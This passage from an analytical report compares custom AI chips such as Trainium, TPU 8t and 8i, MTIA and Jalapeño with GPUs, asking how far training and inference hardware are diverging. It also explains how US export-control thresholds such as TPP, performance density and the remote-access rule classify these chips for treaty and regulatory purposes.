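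The evidence that Trainium can handle a whole training run is firmer, but it comes from less prominent models. *HLAT* describes language models that Amazon researchers pre-trained on Trainium, meaning that they used the chips for the main stage of training, in which a model learns from text. The models matched the quality of LLaMA and OpenLLaMA models of similar size, which were trained on Nvidia GPUs and TPUs respectively. The chief executive of Odyssey, a start-up that makes models of physical environments, said it trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3, as MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026) reports. He was speaking at Amazon's own conference, but he had no obvious reason to misstate the hardware.

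Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon will provide OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity under a supply contract, but does not say whether OpenAI will use it for training or serving. Neither company appears to have named an OpenAI model trained on Trainium.

Not every company with a custom chip uses it for training. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips for inference and trains its frontier models on Nvidia's GPUs. Microsoft uses its Maia 200 to serve OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. The evidence for frontier training on custom chips therefore comes mainly from two chip families and two developers, Google and Anthropic, but it is enough to show that such training is possible. A law that restricted only GPUs would not stop Google from training the next Gemini on its TPUs.

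Both chip families also do a lot of inference. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says much of the activity on Bedrock, the company's service for using models from many developers, already runs on Trainium, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). More specialised versions have begun to appear alongside the general ones, such as Google's TPU 8i for inference and the Trainium3SR. Amazon's next main chip, Trainium4, will again handle both training and inference, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026).

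### How much of the world's AI hardware this is

Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. A Trainium2 has about half the computing power of a Trainium3, or about 64 percent of an H100's, so the campus had the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s. A single training run using all the chips at 40 percent of peak speed would reach the 10<sup>24</sup>-operation ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in a little over two hours.

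In the same month, Anthropic committed to using up to one million TPUs, the largest deal in the history of Google's cloud business. If Anthropic used the full million and all of them were seventh-generation Ironwoods, they would equal about 2.3 million H100s. Google will deliver the chips over time.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents. Rainier would have been about 2 percent of that total, and a million Ironwoods about 15 percent. The total has since grown, so the TPUs' share will be smaller when they arrive.

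Estimates of custom chips' share depend on what one counts. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia about 70 percent of the AI chip market and cites a projection that servers with ASICs will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. Neither figure measures computing power. In the shipment figure, a server with a few weak chips counts as much as one with many strong ones. That figure also includes inference chips such as Meta's, so custom chips used for training must make up a smaller share.

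The research institute Epoch AI instead adds up the computing power of the chips each company owns. By this measure Google had the most at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs, which aren't GPUs. The figure is an uncertain estimate because, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, most companies don't disclose how many chips they sell or ship. Nvidia has disclosed the most. The numbers for TPUs and Trainium are harder to check, since Google and Amazon have built these chips mostly for their own data centres and have few sales to report.

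### From private use to sale

For years, outsiders could use TPUs and Trainium only by renting them in Google's or Amazon's cloud. Google has now begun to sell complete TPU systems for other companies' data centres. Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*, citing the accounts of Google's parent company Alphabet, reports a limited number of signed contracts for these systems. The first revenue came in the second quarter of 2026, and Alphabet expects most of the revenue in 2027.

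Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud, starting at the end of 2027. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that customers kept asking for this. Infobae points out that this is a statement of intent, since Amazon hasn't published prices or a way to order. Amazon plans to start with ready-to-use systems, and TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium in data centres that the company didn't build and with other companies' network equipment.

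Jassy estimates that the chip business would already bring in $50 billion a year if Amazon sold its chips, including those its own cloud uses, at market terms. But TSMC can supply only a limited number of chips a year, so the more Amazon sells, the fewer it can rent out. Renting out a chip brings in money more slowly than selling it but earns more in total, because the chip works for five or six years. Jassy said Amazon will probably review how many to sell and how many to keep every year. The number of Trainium chips that reach other owners could therefore stay small even if demand is high.

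Price may not attract many buyers either. SemiAnalysis puts a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000 and Nvidia's comparable GB200 at $53,000, but iDNES.cz reports that the advantage shrinks to about 14 percent after accounting for operating costs and real-world performance. A buyer would have to weigh that against months of software work.

These sales matter to a regulator because they spread TPUs among more owners. A regulator could once have counted nearly all TPUs by asking Google. In future it would also need to know who the buyers are, as it already does for GPUs.

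The largest companies, including those that sell custom chips, still use them to supplement GPUs. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud division, said in December that the division plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Anthropic is assembling a team to design its own chip.

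## Where chip designs are separating and where they are merging

A developer with billions of dollars of inference work can afford a separate chip for it, and in 2026 several companies announced one. Google included separate training and inference chips in the same TPU generation. Meta set out a series of chips mainly for inference, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, and Nvidia and Amazon each added specialised decoding hardware.

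Training chips and GPUs are becoming more alike. Training and inference chips are diverging in their balance of arithmetic and memory, but each can still do the other's work. Only decode chips are becoming a distinct kind of hardware, and they have barely reached customers.

### Google's training chip and inference chip

Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference in April 2026. The first TPU could only do inference, so Quartz can't be quite right that every earlier generation used a single chip for both jobs. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers told the chip-design conference that the company has roughly alternated between designs optimised for inference and designs optimised for training, and now makes one of each in the same year. They said they separated the chips because circuits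 a workload doesn't use still take up area and part of the power budget.

The specifications below are Google's own. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives most of the specifications for the new chips. The link speeds come from Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* and ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. The figures for Ironwood, the previous generation, come from Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*.

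| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use, according to Google | Training and inference | Large-scale pre-training | Serving, sampling and reasoning |
| Peak operations per second | 4.6 quadrillion (8-bit) | 12.6 quadrillion (4-bit) | 10.1 quadrillion (4-bit) |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
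| Link bandwidth per chip | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Network layout | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Most chips in one pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The 8t has 11 percent less HBM bandwidth than Ironwood, and the 8i has 17 percent more. The 8i also has three times the SRAM, so it can keep more of the key-value cache on the chip. At 4-bit precision, the 8t can perform about 1,930 operations for each byte it reads from memory. The 8i can perform about 1,170, and a lower ratio is what one would expect in a chip meant for decoding.

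The differences between the 8t and the 8i are still modest. The 8i has 80 percent of the 8t's peak arithmetic speed, a third more memory and the same link bandwidth. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, a training run that took eight weeks on 8t chips would take ten weeks on the same number of 8i chips.

The network is probably a bigger obstacle. In a 3D torus, each chip connects to its neighbours in a grid whose opposite edges join up. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels half the length of each side, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This layout suits dense training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. A mixture-of-experts model may need to send a token from any chip to any other, so Google gave the 8i a layout called Boardfly, with more direct links between distant groups of chips. This cuts the longest route in a pod of 1,024 chips to seven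 hops. But an 8i pod has only about one eighth as many chips as an 8t pod, and a frontier training run would have to spread over many pods.

Even one 8i pod is a large training machine, though. With 1,024 chips active, it has 295 TB of HBM, while the training state of a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB. If the 8i's 16-bit speed is a quarter of its 4-bit speed, and training runs at 40 percent of that 16-bit speed, the pod would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about 11 days.

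Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that "both chips can run various workloads" and that specialisation makes them more efficient. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both support "the full AI lifecycle", and they recommend the 8i for post-training as well as serving. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists the 8i as optimised for inference and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning here could mean only generating rollouts, or it could include updating the weights.

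Google has published little evidence of how much the specialisation matters. It claims that the 8t gives up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training, and that the 8i gives up to 80 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood in inference. Each figure compares a new chip with the old one on the work the new chip does best. Training the same model on the 8t and the 8i would be a more useful test.

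### The training chip that Google sells for inference

In November 2026 Google added the TPU 8tx, which it offers for confidential inference, in which the hardware protects a customer's data and model weights even while the chip is using them. Banks and governments might want this if they run AI agents on sensitive records.

The 8tx has the same silicon as the 8t, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Google changed the equipment around the chip, replacing its own Arm-based host processors with AMD's and the torus with a Boardfly network. Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* reports Google's claim that this cuts delays by up to half compared with the 8t, with almost no loss of performance. Customers can also use the 8tx to fine-tune a model on private data, distil a large model into a smaller one, or train agents through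 reinforcement learning. Google Cloud calls it "great for small-scale training".

ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) quotes Google's explanation for adding a product so soon after the first two. A new chip takes several years, but a new "system" combines an existing chip with different computing, networking and storage equipment, which Tom's Hardware reports takes months. Google can therefore use the same die for training in one product and inference in another, and make that switch much faster than it could design a new chip.

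Ironwood, by contrast, has moved from inference toward training. In April 2025, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* (2025) described it as intended for inference, and Google called it the first TPU built specifically for that purpose. By November, Google was offering Ironwood for both training and low-latency inference, and its product page now lists large-scale training first. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's order of more than a million TPUs is mainly for training. Ironwood also performs well at inference, delivering up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in SemiAnalysis' tests.

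Given Ironwood's history, the labels on the eighth generation may not match how customers use the chips, which Google Cloud still marked as "coming soon" in November 2026. Customers may train models on the 8i if they can't get enough 8t chips, or serve models on the 8t between training runs.

### Inference chips that keep what training needs

Meta's MTIA series appears to be moving steadily from training to inference. The MTIA 300, already in production, trains the models that rank posts and recommend content. Meta describes the MTIA 400 as a general chip and the MTIA 450 and 500, both due in 2027, as inference chips with training as a secondary use.

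Judged by its ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, the MTIA 300 training chip is better suited to decoding than the 400 or the 500. At 8 bits, it performs about 200 operations per byte of memory bandwidth, compared with about 650 for the 400 and 360 for the 500. This is probably because it trains recommendation models, which look up entries in very large tables and do little arithmetic on each one. The right balance between arithmetic and memory depends on the kind of model, so a measure that separates training from inference for language models can fail for other models.

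The MTIA 500 also has more arithmetic capacity than the MTIA 400, the general chip it follows. Tom's Hardware lists 5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for the 500 and 3 quadrillion for the 400. The H100 performs just under 1 quadrillion. The 500 is relatively worse at training because bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic, but a data centre full of 500s would still have more training capacity than one with the same number of 400s. The three latest chips share a chassis, rack and network, so Meta can replace one with another in the same building.

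OpenAI built Jalapeño for inference, but the chip has most of the features a training chip would need. Like a TPU, it multiplies matrices in a systolic array, and it reads rewritable weights from HBM at 15.4 TB per second. It also has units for 32-bit arithmetic, which OpenAI's engineers used to run a fluid simulation as a demonstration.

Up to 2,048 of OpenAI's inference chips can also share a high-speed network. Slower links would have been an easy way to save money, but Shan and colleagues explain that this network accounts for only about 10 percent of the system's cost. It gives OpenAI room for future models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters or for much longer prompts.

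None of this shows that Jalapeño trains well. OpenAI has published only inference results, and nobody appears to have demonstrated the backward pass on the chip. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, describes Jalapeño as inference-only and expects OpenAI to rely on Nvidia for training. That division of work may simply be the best use of the two kinds of hardware. A company that can buy enough GPUs has little reason to write training software for its inference chip, but it might do so if it lost access to them.

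Amazon's chip design division, Annapurna, first designed separate chips for inference (Inferentia) and training (Trainium), then largely combined them. When Amazon released its Trainium3 systems, it advertised savings on both training and inference. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 gives better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' inference benchmark.

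Amazon seems to be moving away from Inferentia, though it has not formally ended the line. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware still described Inferentia as a separate line that Amazon had maintained since 2019, but Amazon's new inference hardware now carries the Trainium name. Trainium4, which Amazon plans to deploy in the second half of 2027, will support a method of compressing the key-value cache. Hardwareluxx reports that this method cut the cache's memory use by about 70 percent in Amazon's own tests. The compression mainly helps inference, but Amazon also intends Trainium4 for training.

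Training and inference chips are diverging in emphasis, most clearly at Google, but not in what they can run. The split would be much deeper than the specifications suggest if direct tests showed that the 8i or the MTIA 500 took five or ten times as long as its sibling to train the same large model, with competent software on both. It would also be deeper if makers began to sell high-volume inference chips without usable 16-bit arithmetic or without fast links. The current difference in emphasis would look temporary if Google returned to a single chip, or if a frontier developer disclosed a full training run on 8i chips.

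### Training chips and GPUs

Tom's Hardware interprets the new inference chips as a sign that custom chips will take over inference while GPUs keep training. That describes Meta, and probably OpenAI, but Google and Anthropic train frontier models on custom chips. For them, the question is whether a TPU or a Trainium has become a different kind of machine from a GPU.

The table compares the balance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth across makers, which is one way to check whether designs are separating or merging. It uses peak 4-bit speeds, and the Rubin figure is the one Tom's Hardware gives for training. The Trainium4 figure is less certain. It comes from Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, a summary of an article in The Register, and depends on the assumption that Amazon's targets apply to each chip.

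| Chip | Use named by its maker | 4-bit operations per byte of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Mainly training | 1,930 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | Both | 1,590 |
| MTIA 400 | Both | 1,300 |
| TPU 8i | Mainly inference | 1,170 |
| MTIA 450 | Mainly inference | 1,140 |
| MTIA 500 | Mainly inference | 1,090 |
| Trainium4 (targets) | Both | 1,020 |
| Jalapeño | Inference | 870 |

The GPU falls between Google's training chip and Google's inference chip. Trainium4, which Amazon will sell for training, falls below Google's and Meta's inference chips. All eight chips are within a factor of about 2.2 of each other, and guessing a chip's purpose from this number would often give the wrong answer.

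GPUs have adopted matrix-multiplication circuits and the same short number formats as custom chips. Rubin performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly three times as many as the 8t, and has more than three times the 8t's memory bandwidth. GPUs have therefore not fallen behind as training hardware. But a Rubin GPU contains more silicon than one 8t, so it may not be cheaper or more efficient for the same work.

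Custom chips have also adopted features of general processors. Jalapeño has a cache instead of the software-managed memory used in TPUs and Trainium, and its cores can reorder instructions as they run, like a CPU's. OpenAI chose this design partly to avoid fixed delays that slow down small jobs. Shan and colleagues call it a large departure from the pattern in other accelerators. The old contrast between GPUs and custom chips therefore doesn't fit every new design.

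The systems around the chips are merging as well. Amazon will be able to connect its Trainium4 chips with NVLink Fusion, a version of the interconnect that NVIDIA developed for GPUs and now offers to other chipmakers. Google Cloud has released TorchTPU, which runs ordinary PyTorch code on TPUs so that developers don't have to learn a separate programming interface. Google Cloud's customers include Citadel Securities, a trading firm that uses TPUs for quantitative research. As it becomes easier to move other kinds of work to TPUs, they look less like single-purpose devices.

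GPUs are still more versatile and have more mature software. These differences matter to users, but they have little effect on whether a chip can train a frontier model.

Training chips are therefore not diverging from data-centre GPUs in any way that affects training. It would be evidence of divergence if Nvidia started selling training chips that can't run ordinary GPU programs, because the GPU itself would then have split, or if custom chips gained a large lead in training that GPUs failed to close over several generations. That lead would have to come from the chips' design rather than Nvidia's profit margin, so price comparisons alone would not establish it. Google claims a 2.7-fold improvement for the 8t over Ironwood but doesn't compare it directly with Nvidia's chips, so the claim doesn't show whether such a lead exists.

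### Chips for decoding alone

Decode chips depart from this pattern by replacing HBM with SRAM. Interfax's *Amazon представила новый ИИ-чип и новую ИИ-модель* reports that Nvidia licensed technology for $17 billion from Groq, whose chips keep weights in SRAM. In 2026, Nvidia began to offer a system that combines Rubin GPUs with hardware based on Groq's design. Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's LPX as a second type of chip for decoding.

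Amazon announced a similar pair in December 2026. Its existing Trainium3 chips process the prompt, and the new Trainium3SR, which has no HBM, generates the answer. Hardwareluxx reports 512 GB of SRAM and 41,000 TB per second of memory bandwidth, and attributes the 512 GB to a single chip. That must be the figure for a whole system, as Head Topics reports, because even Google's TPU 8i has only 384 MB. With that much per chip, a system would need more than 1,300 chips. Amazon's chip presumably holds more SRAM than Google's, but the system must still be large.

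Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by its memory capacity shows how unusual this is:

*full reads per second = memory bandwidth ÷ memory capacity*

The result is the number of times per second that the hardware could read everything in its memory. It is about 30 for both Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, and its inference chip, the TPU 8i. Rubin, which has newer HBM, reaches 76. A Trainium3SR decode system reaches about 80,000, roughly a thousand times the Rubin figure.

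This number limits decoding speed. If dense weights filled a TPU 8i's memory, the chip could produce at most 30 tokens per second for one user. Operators get higher speeds from HBM by spreading a model over many chips, so each chip reads fewer weights, but communication between the chips adds delay. Amazon claims its Ergo model reaches up to 2,200 tokens per second with both kinds of chip, compared with more than 400 on Trainium3 alone.

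SRAM offers this speed but has less capacity than HBM. Ergo's weights take up at least 626 GB at 4 bits, too much for one Trainium3SR system. Training a model of Ergo's size would require 17.6 TB of state, before counting activations. That would fit in the HBM of one 144-chip Trainium3 server, which holds about 20.7 TB, but it would fill 35 Trainium3SR systems. A developer with a choice of hardware would be unlikely to train a frontier model on Trainium3SR.

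But a Trainium3SR could probably train a model. SRAM is rewritable, unlike the weight memory in a single-model chip, so the weights can change at every step. At 16 bytes per parameter, 512 GB would hold the training state of a 32-billion-parameter model. Training would need suitable software, and how long it took would depend on the chip's arithmetic speed, which Amazon hasn't published.

The systems that Amazon and Nvidia have announced process prompts on Trainium3 and Rubin respectively, and both chips also train well. UDN's *AWS re:Invent 登場 Trainium4與3SR雙晶片+代理式資安受矚目* (2026) notes that Trainium3 can handle training and general inference on its own, with the SRAM chip added for fast output.

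OpenAI, however, decided against a separate decode chip for Jalapeño. One drawback of separate chips is that the mix of work shifts. Another, Shan and colleagues point out, is that the system has to send each prompt's key-value cache across the network before the answer can begin, which takes longer for longer prompts. They think separate chips can still be worthwhile where demand is large, steady and predictable. Amazon may have such demand from some customers, and it can use spare Trainium3 chips for other work, though spare Trainium3SR chips would be harder to reuse.

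Google has instead enlarged an ordinary inference chip. Its TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, which doubles the memory bandwidth to about 17.2 TB per second and the SRAM to 768 MB. Jalapeño, an HBM design, produced more than 700 tokens per second for a single user on DeepSeek R1 without speculative decoding. This result is not directly comparable with Amazon's, because Ergo is a different model and Amazon may have used other techniques to speed it up. Still, it suggests that the practical advantage of SRAM is far smaller than the thousandfold difference in full reads per second.

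Decode chips are diverging in design from both GPUs and other inference chips, but it is much less certain whether they will become a large part of the market. Amazon offers its fast mode for Ergo only as a limited preview, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia has disclosed how many decode chips it has installed. AMD's purchase of Taalas, however, suggests that chipmakers expect a market for very fast inference.

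The judgement would change if HBM chips nearly matched the speed of chips without HBM at a lower cost per token, or if buyers would not pay extra for faster answers. Amazon and Nvidia could then drop the separate chip and put more SRAM into their general ones, as Amazon did when it moved inference from Inferentia to Trainium. Large repeat orders for chips without HBM would be evidence that the separation will last.

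## The lines existing law and treaty proposals draw between chips

Governments began sorting AI chips well before training and inference designs started to separate. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It has moved the line several times since, and Nvidia has twice designed chips to fall just below it. The rules have relied on arithmetic speed, links between chips, silicon area, memory bandwidth and, since November 2026, the home country of the company that rents the chips. None of the rules depends on whether a chip is a GPU or an ASIC, or whether it suits training or inference.

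### The TPP formula

Most of these rules use total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation*

The speeds come from the manufacturer's own performance claims, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the H20, the weaker GPU that Nvidia made for China, performs 296 trillion:

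*H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

*H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368*

At 16 bits the H100 is half as fast, but each operation counts for twice as much, so its TPP stays almost the same. A maker therefore gains no advantage under the formula by quoting one number format instead of another. The formula applies equally to a GPU, a TPU or any other chip that multiplies matrices. It doesn't account for how fast memory can supply the multipliers with data.

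### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule controlled chips that scored at least 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia's leading GPU when the rule was drafted, the A100, scored 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 GB per second.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing either the arithmetic or the links. It slowed the links and kept the arithmetic at full speed. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB per second to 400.

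Link speed bears more directly on training than any other measure in these rules, but the H800's 400 GB per second was enough for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of the chips. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than three times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

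### Performance density and the data-centre test

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the previous year's rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that performance density replaced link speed as a criterion. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of link speed, so the A800 and H800 became controlled.

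A limit on TPP alone would encourage makers to sell more and smaller chips. If Nvidia could cut an H100 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below 4,800, and a buyer could link eight of them together. Performance density prevents this:

*performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres*

The applicable area is the area of silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of it, which gives a density of 19.4, and each of the eight pieces would have the same density. The 2023 rule controls data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92.

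The rule treats other chips more leniently. The table shows what a seller has to do before exporting to China.

| Chip's performance | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Get a licence | Notify BIS |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Get a licence | Nothing |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 to 4,800 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS | Nothing |
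| Anything lower | Nothing | Nothing |

The notification tier covers what Mondaq calls a "gray zone" of chips that fall below the main limits but might still defeat the rule's purpose. BIS can review such a sale before it happens and decide to require a licence.

The right-hand column is the closest the export rules come to separating AI chips from graphics chips, and it does not depend on the chip itself. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285. The L40S, a data-centre product with the same die design, has a TPP of about 5,864. A seller has to get a licence for the L40S but only has to notify BIS about the 4090. Nvidia then made a slightly slower card for China, the 4090D, which had a TPP below 4,800 and needed neither a licence nor a notice.

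### Why the H20 passed

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which one part of the notification tier begins. It uses about as much silicon as the H100 but has much less arithmetic capacity, so its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 at which the other part begins. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence or a notification.

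The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and it no longer limited the speed of links between chips. Nvidia gave the H20 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB per second, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB per second for the H100. It also restored the link speed to 900 GB per second, more than twice that of the H800.

For a single user, the H20's extra memory bandwidth makes it about 20 percent faster than the H100 at producing tokens. Its extra memory capacity widens the gap by letting it serve more users at once. In the 70-billion-parameter example at 8 bits, with conversations of 8,192 tokens, one H20 has room for 19 users and one H100 has room for seven. The same step-time formula gives a total of about 800 tokens per second for the H20 and about 300 for the H100.

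This advantage holds only for decoding, and only for fairly small batches. An H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H100 to process a prompt. On a server with eight linked chips and 295 users, the H20's slower arithmetic would limit its output to about 60 percent of the H100's. "Strong at inference" is therefore too broad a description of the H20.

The H20 is also the most specialised GPU that Nvidia has sold in large numbers. It performs 74 8-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory, against about 590 for the H100 and 200 for Meta's MTIA 300. Nvidia chose this balance because BIS had limited processing performance but not memory bandwidth, not because customers wanted it. So a law can make chip designs diverge, though here it did so by accident, and the H20 was still a programmable chip that could train models.

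### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. BIS imposed the requirement by letter without changing the published thresholds, so other companies could not look up the new limits when designing chips.

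BIS had already restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* recounts. Until then, its AI hardware controls had focused on processors. The rule covered separate memory stacks, which a company such as Huawei could have built into its own chips, but not memory already packaged with a processor, so China could still import the same kind of memory inside an H20.

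The government soon changed its mind about the H20. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

Both sides accepted the same specifications but disagreed about the purpose of the controls. Leicht's case for the sale had some force if the purpose was to stop China from training frontier models, because it takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. But the H20 was close to the worst chip to exempt if the controls were meant to limit how much AI China could use.

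Even on the narrower view, limiting buyers to the H20 restricted training less than it appeared to. A thousand H20s running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 98 days, and the fast links between them would help sustain that speed. In reinforcement learning, a developer could also generate the rollouts on H20s and use fewer H800s to update the weights. The dispute therefore counts against using any threshold on arithmetic speed to limit only training.

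### The H200 rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy further in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and Macau. BIS now reviews those applications individually. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X and says the change follows a decision President Trump announced in December 2025.

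The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 TB per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times that of the H20, whose export the same government had stopped nine months earlier.

To qualify for the lenient review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919 and bandwidth of about 6,000 GB per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products it had already decided to consider. The second limit brought memory bandwidth into a published rule for finished AI chips, so a maker can no longer qualify by cutting arithmetic performance and adding unlimited bandwidth.

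The two limits cap both training speed and decoding speed, regardless of the kind of chip. Amazon's Trainium3, with a TPP of about 20,100 and memory bandwidth of 4,900 GB per second, also falls within them.

Most of the other conditions concern the sale, not the chip. The text in the Federal Register caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of its shipments to US customers. Exports must not divert factory capacity from US buyers, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely.

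### Renting instead of buying

That last condition points to the largest gap in the export controls, which let a company use a chip without owning it. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese developer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review.

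The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and approved data-centre companies. It would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. An exception for small amounts of computing power would have let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

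The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 while the agency was still collecting comments. The rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The government uses "super intelligence", or SI, here to mean AI in general, and the rule applies the term even to software that recommends products.

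The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The next table shows how much hardware it takes to exceed the limit. The GPU numbers come from National Law Review, and the others from applying the same formula to the custom chips' published speeds.

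| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,136 | 596 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 40,400 | 298 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 50,400 | 239 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 19 days and complete a frontier run of the size Peake gives in a little over a year. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule's exception allowed more than twice as much. But the Diffusion Rule's figure limited a buyer's yearly imports, while the new threshold limits the capacity that restricted customers can use.

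An operator can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a single system, even if the link is only digital.

The H20 may still fall outside the rule, which covers chips in the main export category for advanced processors. The H20's TPP and density are below that category's 2023 thresholds. Unless BIS treats it separately, as it did in 2025, a Chinese company could apparently rent any number of H20s abroad without using up the 12 million.

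### Customer and use

The law can now treat two identical racks of GPUs differently depending on who rents them. The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. Companies cannot use licence exceptions, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

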